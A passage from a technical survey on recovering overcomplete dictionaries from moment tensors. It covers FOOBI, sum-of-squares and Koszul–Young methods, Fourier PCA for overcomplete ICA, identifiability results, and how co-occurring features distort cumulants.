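When the atoms are the three coordinate directions and (1, 1, 1)/√3, the weighted sums of the four matrices A_iA_iᵀ are exactly the symmetric 3 × 3 matrices whose off-diagonal entries are all equal. If such a matrix has the form xxᵀ, then x_1x_2 = x_1x_3 = x_2x_3. If this common value is nonzero, x is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). If it is zero, at most one coordinate of x is nonzero, so x is a multiple of a coordinate direction. The only rank-one matrices in the subspace are therefore multiples of the four A_iA_iᵀ, so the fourth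 cumulant determines all four atoms.

The three atoms in the plane show how FOOBI can fail. Their tensor squares are independent, but a 2 × 2 matrix has only one determinant, so the three columns of the pair matrix are multiples of one another. The linear system therefore has a five-dimensional solution space instead of a three-dimensional one. No algorithm could recover these atoms from their fourth cumulant, because rotating them all by the same angle leaves it unchanged.

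Counting dimensions gives a general upper limit on the number of atoms m that FOOBI can recover. For symmetric matrices X and Y, the arrays Φ(X, Y) span a space of dimension n²(n² − 1)/12. The pair matrix has m(m − 1)/2 columns, which lie in this space, so they can be linearly independent only if m is at most about n²/√6, or 0.41n². The limit is exactly four atoms for n = 3 and about 408,000 for n = 1,000.

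The 2007 paper claimed that the method handles up to n(n + 1)/2 atoms for generic tensors. In 2023 Nathaniel Johnston, Benjamin Lovitz and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan found an error in its proof and proved the claim only up to (n − 1)²/4. Dastidar, Weicht and Wein (2025), in *Improving the Threshold for Finding Rank-1 Matrices in a Subspace*, raise this to (n − 2)²/2. They also show that the analysis must fail beyond about n²/√2, which their experiments suggest is the true limit.

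Their bounds are for tensors whose four factors are separate generic vectors. In a dictionary learner's tensor the four factors are the same atom, and the limit of 0.41n² rules out (n − 2)²/2 once n is large. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (2025) treats symmetric tensors directly, with a different algorithm. It proves that the algorithm recovers up to 2n − 1 generic atoms in n dimensions at order 4. It also conjectures that the algorithm reaches a constant times n², with computer-assisted proofs for dimensions 3 to 18.

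### Why noise is hard to analyse

All these generic results assume an exact tensor. Noise causes a problem in step 2 of FOOBI. If two eigenvalues of UUᵀ are close together, a tiny error can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle, which changes the coefficients of the linear system in step 4. Smoothed analysis shows that the smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero, but current techniques do not show that the eigenvalues are well separated from one another.

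Bhaskara and colleagues show in their 2018 paper on decoupling that these rotations do no harm. The noise can turn H into a very different matrix, but one still close to HP for some orthogonal P. The linear system then changes completely, and its solutions rotate by the same P. When step 6 multiplies the two results, P cancels and the product is close to U.

Their proof allows an error of ε^c divided by the c′-th power of the product of the two condition numbers, where ε is the required accuracy. They did not work out the constants c and c′ but estimate both at around 8 and think they could be improved. If both condition numbers are only 10 and the required accuracy is 0.1, the allowed error is about 10⁻²⁴, and reaching it by averaging samples would take around 10⁴⁸ of them. By the theorem, the number of samples is polynomial, but nobody could collect that many.

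### A sum-of-squares version

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) gave the first noise-tolerant smoothed guarantee for order-4 tensors. The algorithm searches for vectors x such that x ⊗ x lies close to the estimated column space of the flattened tensor.

Solving polynomial constraints directly is hard in general. A sum-of-squares relaxation instead searches for a table of numbers that resemble the moments, up to some chosen degree, of a probability distribution over solutions. The table must satisfy the constraints and assign a non-negative average to the square of every low-degree polynomial. It is called a pseudo-distribution because it may not come from any actual distribution. A semidefinite program (a linear program with the added requirement that certain matrices have no negative eigenvalues) finds one in polynomial time when the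 degree is fixed. Any inequality with a low-degree sum-of-squares proof also holds for pseudo-distributions. Barak and colleagues had already used these relaxations for dictionaries with dependent coefficients.

The proof of uniqueness in Ma and colleagues has this form.

1. If x ⊗ x is close to the column space, it equals α_1A_1 ⊗ A_1 + … + α_mA_m ⊗ A_m plus a small error.
2. The tensor x ⊗ x ⊗ x ⊗ x is then close to the sum of α_iα_j A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_j ⊗ A_j over all i and j.
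3. Swapping the second and third indices does not change x ⊗ x ⊗ x ⊗ x, but it turns the terms into A_i ⊗ A_j ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_j. Subtracting one expression from the other removes the terms with i = j, so the sum of α_iα_j(A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_j ⊗ A_j − A_i ⊗ A_j ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_j) over i ≠ j is small.
4. If the arrays in brackets are far from linearly dependent, the sum of α_i²α_j² over i ≠ j is also small. Only one of the α_i can then be large, and x is close to a multiple of that atom.

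Each step has a sum-of-squares proof of degree at most 8, so the conclusion holds for the pseudo-distribution. The algorithm applies random contractions to the pseudo-distribution's moments, as Jennrich's algorithm does, and recovers the atoms from the leading eigenvectors. It also requires the pseudo-distribution to spread evenly over the atoms. Without this requirement, the program could return every atom shifted by the same small vector, and that vector might dominate the eigenvectors.

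Let s_max and s_min be the largest and least singular values of A ⊙ A, and let b be the least singular value of the matrix formed by the arrays in step 4. The condition number of the problem is

κ = (s_max/s_min)³ + s_max⁵/(b²s_min).

The relative error in each atom is at most a constant times κ‖E‖/s_min², where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the error E written as an n² × n² matrix. The dimension does not appear separately in this bound, so if κ stays bounded and s_min stays bounded away from zero as n grows, the algorithm tolerates an E of constant norm. For ρ-perturbed atoms of bounded length, κ is at most polynomial in n and 1/ρ, except with probability exponentially small in a power of n.

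Ma and colleagues state the smoothed result for up to n²/10 atoms, but their proof gives a smaller constant. To obtain independent noise, it splits the coordinates into four blocks of n/4, which shrinks the arrays in step 4 to (n/4)⁴ = n⁴/256 coordinates. The subspace the proof must avoid can have dimension mn²/4, so m must be below about n²/64. The theorem by Bhaskara and colleagues has a similar gap at order 4. It allows nearly n²/4 atoms, but the lemma behind it covers at most n²/16. In both cases the number of atoms still grows like n².

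The semidefinite program takes a lot of computation, since a pseudo-distribution of degree 8 has more than 10¹¹ separate moments for n = 100. FOOBI itself needs only linear algebra, but its linear system is also large, with about m²/2 unknowns.

### Higher even orders

Bhaskara and colleagues also extend FOOBI to tensors of any even order 2ℓ. They flatten the tensor into an n^ℓ × n^ℓ matrix whose column space contains the ℓ-fold powers of the atoms. The new test map swaps only the last index of X with the last index of Y, and still vanishes on every ℓ-fold power of a single vector. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

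For perturbed atoms, the method recovers up to a constant times n^ℓ atoms, where the constant depends on ℓ, and tolerates inverse polynomial error. It fails with probability exponentially small in n. Flattening and Jennrich's algorithm reach only n^(ℓ−1) with moments of the same order. With sixth moments, the limit rises from order n² to order n³.

### Order 3

Third moments are the lowest-order moments that can determine the atoms, but like fifth moments they are useless when the coefficients are symmetric about zero. FOOBI has no counterpart at order 3 because an n² × n² matrix needs four indices.

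Ma and colleagues recover up to about n^1.5 random atoms, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 30,000 when n = 1,000. They use a pseudo-distribution to extrapolate from the third moments of the atoms to the sixth, and then apply random contractions. The method requires the sum of ⟨A_i, x⟩³ over all atoms to be largest when x is close to one of them. This holds for random atoms but can fail for a perturbed worst-case dictionary, where the noise may be much smaller than the atoms. Ma and colleagues posed smoothed recovery beyond n atoms as an open problem, even for n^1.01 atoms, which is about 1,070 in 1,000 dimensions.

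Progress since then has come from generic tensors. Pascal Koiran gave an algorithm for up to 4n/3 terms, and Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, reach (2 − ε)n for any fixed ε > 0. Their starting point is an older method for counting the terms of a tensor. Volker Strassen (1983) took three slices T_1, T_2 and T_3 of an n × n × n tensor and built the 3n × 3n matrix

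[0 T_3 −T_2; −T_3 0 T_1; T_2 −T_1 0].

A single term u ⊗ v ⊗ w has slices w_1uvᵀ, w_2uvᵀ and w_3uvᵀ. Its 3n × 3n matrix is therefore uvᵀ multiplied by each entry of the 3 × 3 matrix

[0 w_3 −w_2; −w_3 0 w_1; w_2 −w_1 0],

which has rank 2 for every non-zero (w_1, w_2, w_3). The matrix of a tensor with m terms then has rank at most 2m. For generic tensors the rank equals 2m until it reaches the size of the matrix, so half the rank gives the number of terms up to 3n/2.

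Koszul–Young flattenings generalise this to 2p + 1 slices. The matrix has C(2p + 1, p)·n rows, and each term contributes rank C(2p, p), where C is the binomial coefficient. The ratio is n(2 − 1/(p + 1)), which is 3n/2 for p = 1, 5n/3 for p = 2 and close to 2n for large p. The matrices grow quickly with p, and reaching 1.9n needs p = 9 and a matrix with 92,378n rows. To find the terms as well as count them, Kothari and colleagues use an algorithm by Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan that finds rank-one matrices in a subspace, the same task that FOOBI solves at order 4.

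Kothari and colleagues prove that no flattening of this type can go beyond 2n, and that flattenings whose entries are polynomials of degree d in the tensor cannot exceed a constant times n, where the constant depends on d. *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier* (2026) shows that linear flattenings cannot exceed 2n − 2 + 2/(n + 1), and that a Koszul–Young flattening reaches this bound for every odd n ≥ 3.

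The result has two gaps for dictionary learning. First, the theorem assumes that the three factors of each term are separate generic vectors. In dictionary learning all three are the same atom, and tensors of that form have measure zero among all tensors, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. Second, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and an exact tensor. Kothari and colleagues leave the effect of noise to future work and point out that the algorithm for rank-one matrices has a noise-tolerant analysis only for subspaces that contain no such matrices. In 2025 Dastidar and colleagues still listed the case of subspaces that do contain them as open.

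As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a robust or smoothed version. The newer work on order 3 extends the exact theory. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) cites only Koiran's algorithm and the Koszul–Young method as efficient for generic overcomplete tensors, and its own algorithm handles at most n terms. Sivan's algorithm handles up to 3n/2 − 1 generic terms, which is below the Koszul–Young limit. The question from 2016 therefore remains open.

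The table lists what each method can recover. "Inverse polynomial" means the method tolerates errors up to some inverse polynomial in n and 1/ρ.

| Order | Atoms | Model | Method | Noise tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n | Smoothed | Jennrich's algorithm | Inverse polynomial |
| 3 | 3n/2 − 1 | Generic | Algorithm by Sivan | Exact tensor only |
| 3 | (2 − ε)n | Generic, with separate factors | Koszul–Young flattening | Exact tensor only |
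| 3 | About n^1.5 | Random | Sum-of-squares | Small constant error |
| 4 | (n − 2)²/2 | Generic, with separate factors | Rank-one matrices in a subspace | Exact tensor only |
| 4 | Constant × n² (stated as n²/10) | Smoothed | Sum-of-squares version of FOOBI | Inverse polynomial, larger when κ is small |
| 5 | About n²/2 | Smoothed | Flattening and Jennrich's algorithm | Inverse polynomial |
| 2ℓ | Constant × n^ℓ | Smoothed | Generalised FOOBI | Inverse polynomial |

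## Overcomplete independent component analysis with a perturbed mixing matrix

Every method in the table starts from a tensor, which a dictionary learner can build from samples if the coefficients are independent of one another. Signal-processing researchers have studied this setting for decades as independent component analysis (ICA). Their standard example is a party where several people talk at once while microphones record the room. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are y = Ax, and the task is to recover the weights A from y alone. The coefficients x_1, …, x_m are called the sources, and A is called the mixing matrix. ICA is overcomplete when there are more sources than microphones (m > n).

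### Sparse dictionaries as a case of ICA

Suppose each atom is active independently with probability p = k/m, and each active coefficient is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coefficients are then independent and non-Gaussian, so learning the dictionary is an ICA problem. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* that maximum-likelihood ICA with Laplace-distributed coefficients is the usual form of sparse coding, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

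The groups of Arora and Agarwal proved guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries that require incoherence and at most about √n active atoms per sample. ICA needs neither condition. The fourth cumulant of y has one term per atom, whatever the angles between the atoms and however many of them are active, and a small perturbation makes A ⊙ A stable even if the adversary started with parallel atoms. With n = 1,000, m = 10,000 and p = 0.1, an average sample combines 1,000 atoms, as many as there are dimensions, yet each atom still enters the cumulant with weight 0.07.

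A learner recovers the atoms from such data but not the coefficients. Wang and Seigal note that knowing A is not enough to determine x when m exceeds n. Sparse recovery can still find x when few atoms are active, but with 1,000 active atoms in 1,000 dimensions, many coefficient vectors fit each sample equally well.

### Reweighting the samples

Goyal and colleagues gave, to their knowledge, the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA. They call it Fourier PCA because in its simplest form it is principal component analysis (finding the eigenvectors of the covariance) on reweighted samples. The idea is based on a method Arie Yeredor proposed in 2000 for square mixing matrices.

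Reweighting the samples lets the covariance identify even the sides of a rotated cube. The method chooses a vector u, gives each sample y the complex weight e^{i⟨u,y⟩}, and computes the covariance with these weights. For example, if a square is scaled to variance one and u has components 0.5 and 0.2 along its two sides, the reweighted variances along those sides are about 1.17 and 1.02. Because these variances differ, the eigenvectors point along the sides, as they would for a box with unequal sides.

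The general method uses the logarithm of the characteristic function,

ψ(u) = log E[e^{i⟨u,y⟩}].

Since ⟨u, y⟩ is the sum of x_i⟨u, A_i⟩ and the coefficients are independent, the expectation factors into one term per coefficient. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, ψ(u) = ψ_1(⟨u, A_1⟩) + … + ψ_m(⟨u, A_m⟩), where ψ_i is the same function for the single variable x_i. Differentiating d times gives a tensor of order d,

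ψ_1^(d)(⟨u, A_1⟩) A_1^{⊗d} + … + ψ_m^(d)(⟨u, A_m⟩) A_m^{⊗d},

where A_i^{⊗d} is the d-fold outer product of A_i. At u = 0 and d = 4 this is the fourth cumulant. At any other u the atoms are the same but their weights are different.

Two such tensors can therefore replace the two random contractions in Jennrich's algorithm. A contraction uses up one index of the tensor, but changing u uses none, so fourth derivatives are enough for up to n(n + 1)/2 atoms. Flattening a single cumulant requires order 5 or 6 to handle that many.

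### The algorithm

For an even order d, usually 4, Fourier PCA works as follows.

1. Draw two vectors α and β whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with a small standard deviation τ.
2. Estimate the d-th derivatives of ψ at α and at β. Each is a combination of averages of products of up to d sample coordinates, with the weights e^{i⟨α,y⟩} or e^{i⟨β,y⟩}.
3. Flatten the two tensors into matrices with n^{d/2} rows and columns. They equal M_α = BD_αBᵀ and M_β = BD_βBᵀ, where the columns of B are the tensor powers A_i^{⊗d/2} and D_α and D_β are diagonal. For d = 4, B is A ⊙ A.
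4. Compute the m leading left singular vectors of M_α and make them the columns of a matrix W. Form the m × m matrix (WᵀM_αW)(WᵀM_βW)⁻¹.
5. Compute its eigenvectors and multiply them by W. The results are the columns of B, up to a complex factor.
6. Multiply each column by the complex number of magnitude one that makes its real part longest, and discard the imaginary part. Find the vector whose d/2-fold power fits the result best. That vector is the atom, up to sign.

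The eigenvalue for atom i in step 5 is ψ_i^(d)(⟨α, A_i⟩)/ψ_i^(d)(⟨β, A_i⟩). As in Jennrich's algorithm, the method fails if two of these ratios are equal.

Suppose the coefficients of the three atoms in the plane are ±1 with total probability p = 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The whole fourth cumulant is then zero, but the fourth derivative of ψ_i(t) = log(2/3 + cos(t)/3) is about t²/9 near t = 0. If α has inner products 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 with the atoms, and β has inner products 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, the eigenvalues are about 9.3, 0.25 and 0.44. These are distinct, and A ⊙ A has condition number √2, so the method recovers all three atoms. FOOBI fails on these atoms for every p.

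The information comes from the sixth cumulant, and the signal is weak. The weights in this example lie between 0.001 and 0.01, and sampling errors are about 1/√N, so detecting the smallest weight takes around a million samples.

### Which cumulants the method uses

Near zero, ψ_i^(d)(t) is a power series whose constant term is, up to sign, the d-th cumulant of x_i and whose later terms contain the higher-order cumulants. If a coefficient had no nonzero cumulants above order d, its weight would be the same at α and β and its eigenvalue would be 1, so two atoms with such coefficients would have equal eigenvalues. Fourier PCA therefore cannot use non-Gaussianity that appears only at order d or below. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, however, every non-Gaussian coefficient has a nonzero cumulant of order above d.

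The learner does not need to know which order that is. For ±1 coefficients with p near 0.079, the sixth cumulant vanishes and the flattened sixth-order method fails, but the eighth cumulant is about −0.13 and keeps the eigenvalues apart.

To prove that the eigenvalues are well separated, Goyal and colleagues truncate the power series after its first reliably large term, which leaves a polynomial in the Gaussian variable ⟨α, A_i⟩. They show that a polynomial of degree e with leading coefficient 1, evaluated at a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, is within ε of any given number with probability at most 4eε^(1/e)/(τ√(2π)). In the overcomplete case ⟨α, A_i⟩ and ⟨α, A_j⟩ are correlated, so the proof uses only the part of A_i orthogonal to A_j. That part has length at least 2σ/√d, where σ is the least singular value of B.

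The choice of τ is a compromise because a large τ makes the discarded terms of the series matter, while a small τ brings the eigenvalues closer together.

### The guarantee and its size

The theorem assumes that σ is positive, that the coefficients' moments are bounded, and that every coefficient has a cumulant of magnitude at least Δ at some order strictly between d and r. The algorithm then returns every atom to within ε, up to sign, with probability at least 3/4. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in m^r, 1/σ^r, 1/τ^r, 1/Δ, 1/ε and the moment bounds. Repeating the algorithm about log(1/δ) times lowers the failure probability to δ.

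For fixed r this is polynomial, but τ must be smaller than roughly the (r − d)-th power of σ/m², so the exponent of m grows like the square of r − d. The proof gives an explicit sufficient number of samples, which is above 10⁵⁰⁰ for 100 atoms, d = 4 and sparse ±1 coefficients detected through their sixth cumulant, even when A ⊙ A is perfectly conditioned. The theorem establishes that the problem is not exponentially hard, but it does not predict how many samples the algorithm needs in practice.

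Gaussian noise drops out here, as it does from the cumulants, because it adds only a quadratic term to ψ. It still increases the estimation error, but four times as many samples compensate for this if the moments of the noise satisfy the same bounds as those of the coefficients.

Goyal and colleagues also write in their introduction that the coefficients need only be d-wise independent, meaning that every group of d coefficients is independent. But their theorem and its proof assume full independence, and d-wise independence does not give the tensor formula away from u = 0. For example, suppose there are five random signs and the fifth is the product of the other four. Any four of them are independent, but the mixed fourth derivative with respect to the first four is about i·t_5 near zero, where t_5 = ⟨u, A_5⟩, so the tensor contains cross terms between different atoms. These terms shrink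 only in proportion to u, while for signs the changes in the weights that separate the eigenvalues shrink faster, like u². The cross terms vanish at u = 0, so a method that uses a single cumulant of order ℓ needs only ℓ-wise independence.

Heavy-tailed coefficients are a separate problem for Fourier PCA, which appears to need at least finite fourth moments. Goyal and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that the characteristic function exists for every distribution, but *Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis* (Anderson, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) points out that its derivatives exist only if the corresponding moments do. For square mixing matrices, that paper reduces the requirement to slightly more than a finite first moment. Its algorithm first makes the atoms orthogonal and then keeps each sample y with probability e^{−‖y‖²/R²}. Because the atoms are orthogonal, this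 probability splits into one factor per coefficient, so the coefficients stay independent. The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be made orthogonal, so this sampling step would make the coefficients dependent. The problem does not arise for ±1 coefficients, since all their moments are finite.

### Perturbed mixing matrices

The result now depends on σ, and perturbing the dictionary gives a lower bound on it. Goyal and colleagues state that for any starting matrix with n(n − 1)/2 columns, the least singular value of A ⊙ A after a ρ-perturbation is at least ρ² divided by a fixed power of n, except with probability 1/n^c for some constant c > 0.

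The later bounds by Anari, Bhaskara and their colleagues improve on this. They have an exponentially small failure probability and an explicit power of ρ/n, and they allow slightly more atoms. The lower failure probability matters especially for Fourier PCA, because its sample bound includes a high power of 1/σ.

Combining those bounds with the theorem on Fourier PCA gives a guarantee for dictionary learning. An adversary may choose any dictionary of up to almost n²/2 atoms, and after a small random perturbation a learner can recover the perturbed dictionary from polynomially many samples. The coefficients must be fully independent, but there is no condition on the angles between atoms or on how many are active. The smoothed version of Jennrich's algorithm, applied to the sixth cumulant, gives a similar result but uses a much larger tensor.

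### When the distribution determines the atoms

If two atoms are parallel, their coefficients merge into one and no method can separate them. Wang and Seigal cite a 2004 theorem by Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showing that if no coefficient is Gaussian, the distribution of y determines A if and only if no two columns of A are parallel, however many atoms there are.

The condition also matches what Fourier PCA needs, which is that some tensor power of the atoms is linearly independent. According to Goyal and colleagues, this holds exactly when no two atoms are parallel. The power may be high. For example, ten lines in the plane need the ninth power, because symmetric tensors of order e on a plane form a space of dimension e + 1. Fourier PCA would then need derivatives of order 18 and cumulants of order 19 or more. This agrees with the finding that, for ten equally spaced lines with equally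 distributed coefficients, no cumulant below order 20 depends on how the lines are rotated together.

A sparse coefficient is zero with positive probability, so it is never Gaussian. But a data set may also contain a dense direction with a Gaussian coefficient in every sample. If there are two such directions, the learner can replace them with rotated mixtures, as with any pair of independent Gaussians. The atoms with non-Gaussian coefficients are still unique, provided that no two atoms, Gaussian or not, are parallel.

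Wang and Seigal settled the remaining case, in which one coefficient is Gaussian. They showed that, if again no two atoms are parallel, A is identifiable for all such coefficients if and only if the span of the matrices A_1A_1ᵀ, …, A_mA_mᵀ contains no matrix of the form bbᵀ except multiples of the A_iA_iᵀ. The condition involves only second-order products of the atoms because a Gaussian coefficient affects only the first two cumulants, the mean and the covariance. The learner finds the other m − 1 atoms from higher cumulants and must identify the last one from the covariance, which is a weighted sum of all the A_iA_iᵀ with unknown weights. A vector b can replace the last atom if the weights on the other atoms can be changed to keep the covariance the same.

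Their counterexample has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With b = (1, 2),

bbᵀ = −A_1A_1ᵀ + 2A_2A_2ᵀ + 2A_3A_3ᵀ,

so the condition fails. To see the ambiguity directly, let s_1 and s_2 be exponentially distributed and g_1 and g_2 standard Gaussian, all independent.

- Give the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the coefficients s_1, s_2 − g_1 + g_2 and g_1 + g_2.
- Give the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) the coefficients s_1 + g_1, s_2 and g_2.

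Suppose the first two atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let s_1 and s_2 be non-Gaussian and g_1 and g_2 standard Gaussian, all independent. The sample (s_1 + g_1 + g_2, s_2 + 2g_2) arises from the third atom (1, 2) with coefficients s_1 + g_1, s_2 and g_2. It also arises from the third atom (1, 1) with coefficients s_1, s_2 + g_2 − g_1 and g_1 + g_2, which are independent because g_1 + g_2 and g_2 − g_1 are. In both cases the coefficients are independent and only the last one is Gaussian, so the distribution of the samples does not determine whether the third atom is (1, 1) or (1, 2).

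The same ambiguity affects every set of three or more pairwise non-parallel atoms in the plane, because their tensor squares span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices. But the four atoms in three dimensions that FOOBI can recover pass the test, because the only rank-one matrices in their span are multiples of their own tensor squares.

Wang and Seigal prove that, for generic atoms and a single Gaussian coefficient, A is identifiable up to m = n(n − 1)/2 and never identifiable above n(n − 1)/2 + 1. For n = 1,000 the limit is 499,500 atoms, which is n fewer than the maximum of 500,500 linearly independent columns in A ⊙ A. There is no such limit on m when none of the coefficients is Gaussian.

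At m = n(n − 1)/2 + 1, whether A is identifiable depends on n. Over the complex numbers, the span then contains 2^(n−1) rank-one symmetric matrices up to scale, and m of these come from the atoms. Solutions that are not real come in pairs, so if the number left over is odd, at least one is real and gives a false candidate for the last atom. This happens whenever n ≥ 4 and n ≡ 0 or 1 (mod 4). For n = 4, there are eight solutions and seven atoms. For n = 6, 16 solutions are left over, and a random dictionary is identifiable with probability strictly between 0 and 1. For n = 3, the four atoms account for all four solutions, so A is identifiable.

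The proof suggests an algorithm that decomposes the fourth cumulant to find the non-Gaussian atoms, adds the covariance to the span of their tensor squares, and numerically searches the resulting space for one more rank-one matrix.

### How the methods perform on samples

Podosinnikova and colleagues compared Fourier PCA and FOOBI with their own method, which estimates only second derivatives. It uses the function log E[e^{⟨t,y⟩}], whose exponent is real. The second derivative of this function at any t is a weighted sum of the matrices A_iA_iᵀ, so the second derivatives at somewhat more than m random points span the same space that FOOBI extracts from the fourth cumulant. They then solve a semidefinite program to find the matrix B in this space, with trace one and no negative eigenvalues, that maximises the inner product with a chosen matrix G. The matrices A_iA_iᵀ are corners of the set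 of allowed matrices, and when the optimum is one of them, it gives an atom. Solving the program again with other choices of G gives the other atoms.

They prove that if the space is known exactly and the atoms are random unit vectors, the program finds an atom with high probability for m up to (2 − ε)n log n. Simulations in 10 to 50 dimensions suggest that it works for m up to about n²/4. The proof does not extend to perturbed worst-case dictionaries.

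In their main finite-sample test, Podosinnikova and colleagues used 30 random atoms in 15 dimensions, with coefficients uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. They varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 210,000 and drew ten new dictionaries for each size. They measured the average angle between true and estimated atoms and counted an atom as recovered when its angle was below about 8 degrees. The semidefinite method did slightly better than FOOBI, and Fourier PCA had larger errors than both. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the estimated fourth derivatives, which fits the weak signals in the example with p = 1/3.

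We can conclude little about sparse dictionaries from this experiment. After scaling to variance one, uniformly distributed coefficients have a fourth cumulant of −1.2, compared with 97 for a ±1 coefficient that is active 1% of the time. Sparse data therefore gives a far stronger signal per active atom, but even with 210,000 samples, each atom would be active in only about 2,100. The dictionaries were also random, so the experiment did not test the case smoothed analysis is meant for, a bad dictionary with a little noise added.

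The methods also differ in the computing resources they need. The table gives the growth rates, omitting constant factors and assuming that the semidefinite method uses a number of points proportional to m.

| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier PCA | n⁴ | Nn⁴ |
| FOOBI | n⁴m² + m⁴ | Nn⁴ + n⁴m² + m⁶ |
| Semidefinite method with second derivatives | mn² | Nmn² |

On real data, Podosinnikova and colleagues ran their method on 6.76 million patches of 7 × 7 pixels from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and looked for 150 atoms in 49 dimensions. It took about two hours on a laptop. They could not run the other two methods at this size, where the leading memory term for FOOBI is about 130 billion numbers. Most of the atoms they found were concentrated in small areas of the patch. The run shows that the method is fast, but its accuracy can't be measured here because nobody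 knows the true atoms of image patches, or whether they exist.

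## What happens to these methods when features occur together

The cumulant formula has one term per atom only because the coefficients are independent. For example, two atoms might each be active with probability p = 0.01 and both be active with probability q = 0.008, where every active coefficient has its own random sign, +1 or −1. This pair occurs together 80 times as often as independent atoms would, since those would both be active with probability p² = 0.0001.

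### Cross terms in the fourth cumulant

The fourth cumulant of the coefficients now has a non-zero entry that involves both atoms:

E[x_1²x_2²] − E[x_1²]E[x_2²] − 2(E[x_1x_2])² = q − p² = 0.0079.

The last expectation is zero because the signs are independent. The entry for either atom alone is p − 3p² = 0.0097, so the cross term is 81% as large. In the tensor of y it multiplies A_1 ⊗ A_1 ⊗ A_2 ⊗ A_2 and the five other orderings of the same four vectors. If a and b are the inner products of a direction u with A_1 and A_2, the pair contributes

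0.0097(a⁴ + b⁴) + 0.0474a²b²

to the fourth cumulant of ⟨u, y⟩. For atoms at right angles, this is 0.0097 along either atom and 0.0167 halfway between them. A method that looks for the direction with the largest fourth cumulant therefore returns a blend of the two.

With s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2, the same expression equals

0.0018(a⁴ + b⁴) + 0.0158(s⁴ + t⁴),

which is what four independent atoms would produce, two of them along A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2 with almost nine times the weight of the true ones. The samples themselves have a similar second description. Four atoms A_1, A_2, A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2, never active together, with probabilities 0.002, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.004 and random signs, generate exactly the same data. This description has more atoms but uses one of them where the original uses two. Only an assumption about the dictionary can decide between them. Incoherence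 favours the original, because (A_1 + A_2)/√2 has an inner product of 0.71 with A_1.

FOOBI fails on this pair for any non-zero cross term, even with an exact tensor. The flattened cumulant gains an extra eigenvector along A_1 ⊗ A_2 + A_2 ⊗ A_1, so its column space contains every symmetric matrix on the plane spanned by the two atoms. Then every direction in that plane passes the rank-one test.

Perturbing the dictionary does not remove the cross term. The number q − p² depends only on the supports, so the cross term is the same for the perturbed atoms Ã_1 and Ã_2 as for the original ones, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of it. The smoothed theorems still apply if every cross term is below the inverse polynomial error they tolerate, but not if one is 81% of the signal.

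With independent random signs, the fourth cumulant depends on the supports only through pairs, so pairwise independent supports are enough at order 4. Atoms that occur together less often than they would if independent distort the cumulant much less than atoms that occur together more often. If two atoms never occur together, their cross term is −p² = −0.0001, about 1% of the diagonal entry.

### Atoms that always occur together

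Suppose two atoms always occur together, with probability p, and have independent standard Gaussian coefficients. The pair then contributes 3(p − p²)(a² + b²)² to the fourth cumulant in a given direction, where a and b are the inner products of that direction with the two atoms. If the atoms are at right angles, this contribution is the same in every direction of their plane. Higher cumulants give no further information because, as Barak and colleagues point out, replacing the pair with rotated mixtures of the two atoms leaves the distribution of the samples unchanged.

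For square, invertible dictionaries, this is nearly the only obstacle. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of any other. Coefficients with independent random signs satisfy this condition no matter how their supports depend on one another. Ribot and colleagues prove that pairwise mean independence makes A identifiable for sufficiently general coefficients. If one coefficient's mean is allowed to depend on one other coefficient, no single cumulant of order 3 or more generically determines A.

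"Sufficiently general" excludes the common case of two atoms with the same frequency. Their method first rescales the data so that the atoms are orthogonal and every coefficient has variance one, which requires m ≤ n. The fourth cumulant then determines the atoms only if the coefficients' own fourth cumulants all differ. For ±1 coefficients these are 1/p − 3, so two atoms with the same frequency have the same value. If both have p = 0.01, both values are 97, and a frame turned by 45 degrees in their plane passes the same test as the true one. If the second atom had p = 0.012, its value would be about 80, and the test could tell the two frames apart.

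### Co-occurrence at a constant multiple of chance

Learning an overcomplete dictionary requires some limit on how often atoms occur together. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) requires that any ℓ atoms be active together at most c^ℓ times as often as if they were independent, for a constant c. The active coefficients must also have mean zero, have magnitudes between 1 and a constant, and be independent given the support.

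Their algorithm first tests whether two samples share an atom, and does not use cumulants. The inner product of two samples with disjoint supports is a sum of k² terms, each with a random sign and magnitude at most μ/√n, so it is typically no larger than kμ/√n. If k is below about √n/(μ log n), an inner product above 1/2 shows that the supports overlap.

The algorithm must then find all the samples that contain a given atom, although each sample belongs to k such groups. It compares triples of samples. If three samples share an atom, a new sample overlaps all of them whenever it contains that atom, which has probability about k/m. If they share none, the new sample typically has to contain three different atoms, one from each support, to overlap all three. There are k³ ways to choose these atoms, each with probability at most c³(k/m)³, so the total is at most c³k⁶/m³. This is well below k/m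 when k is well below m^(2/5), the limit in the theorem for ℓ = 3. Testing larger groups of ℓ samples raises the limit to m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1)), which approaches √m as ℓ grows.

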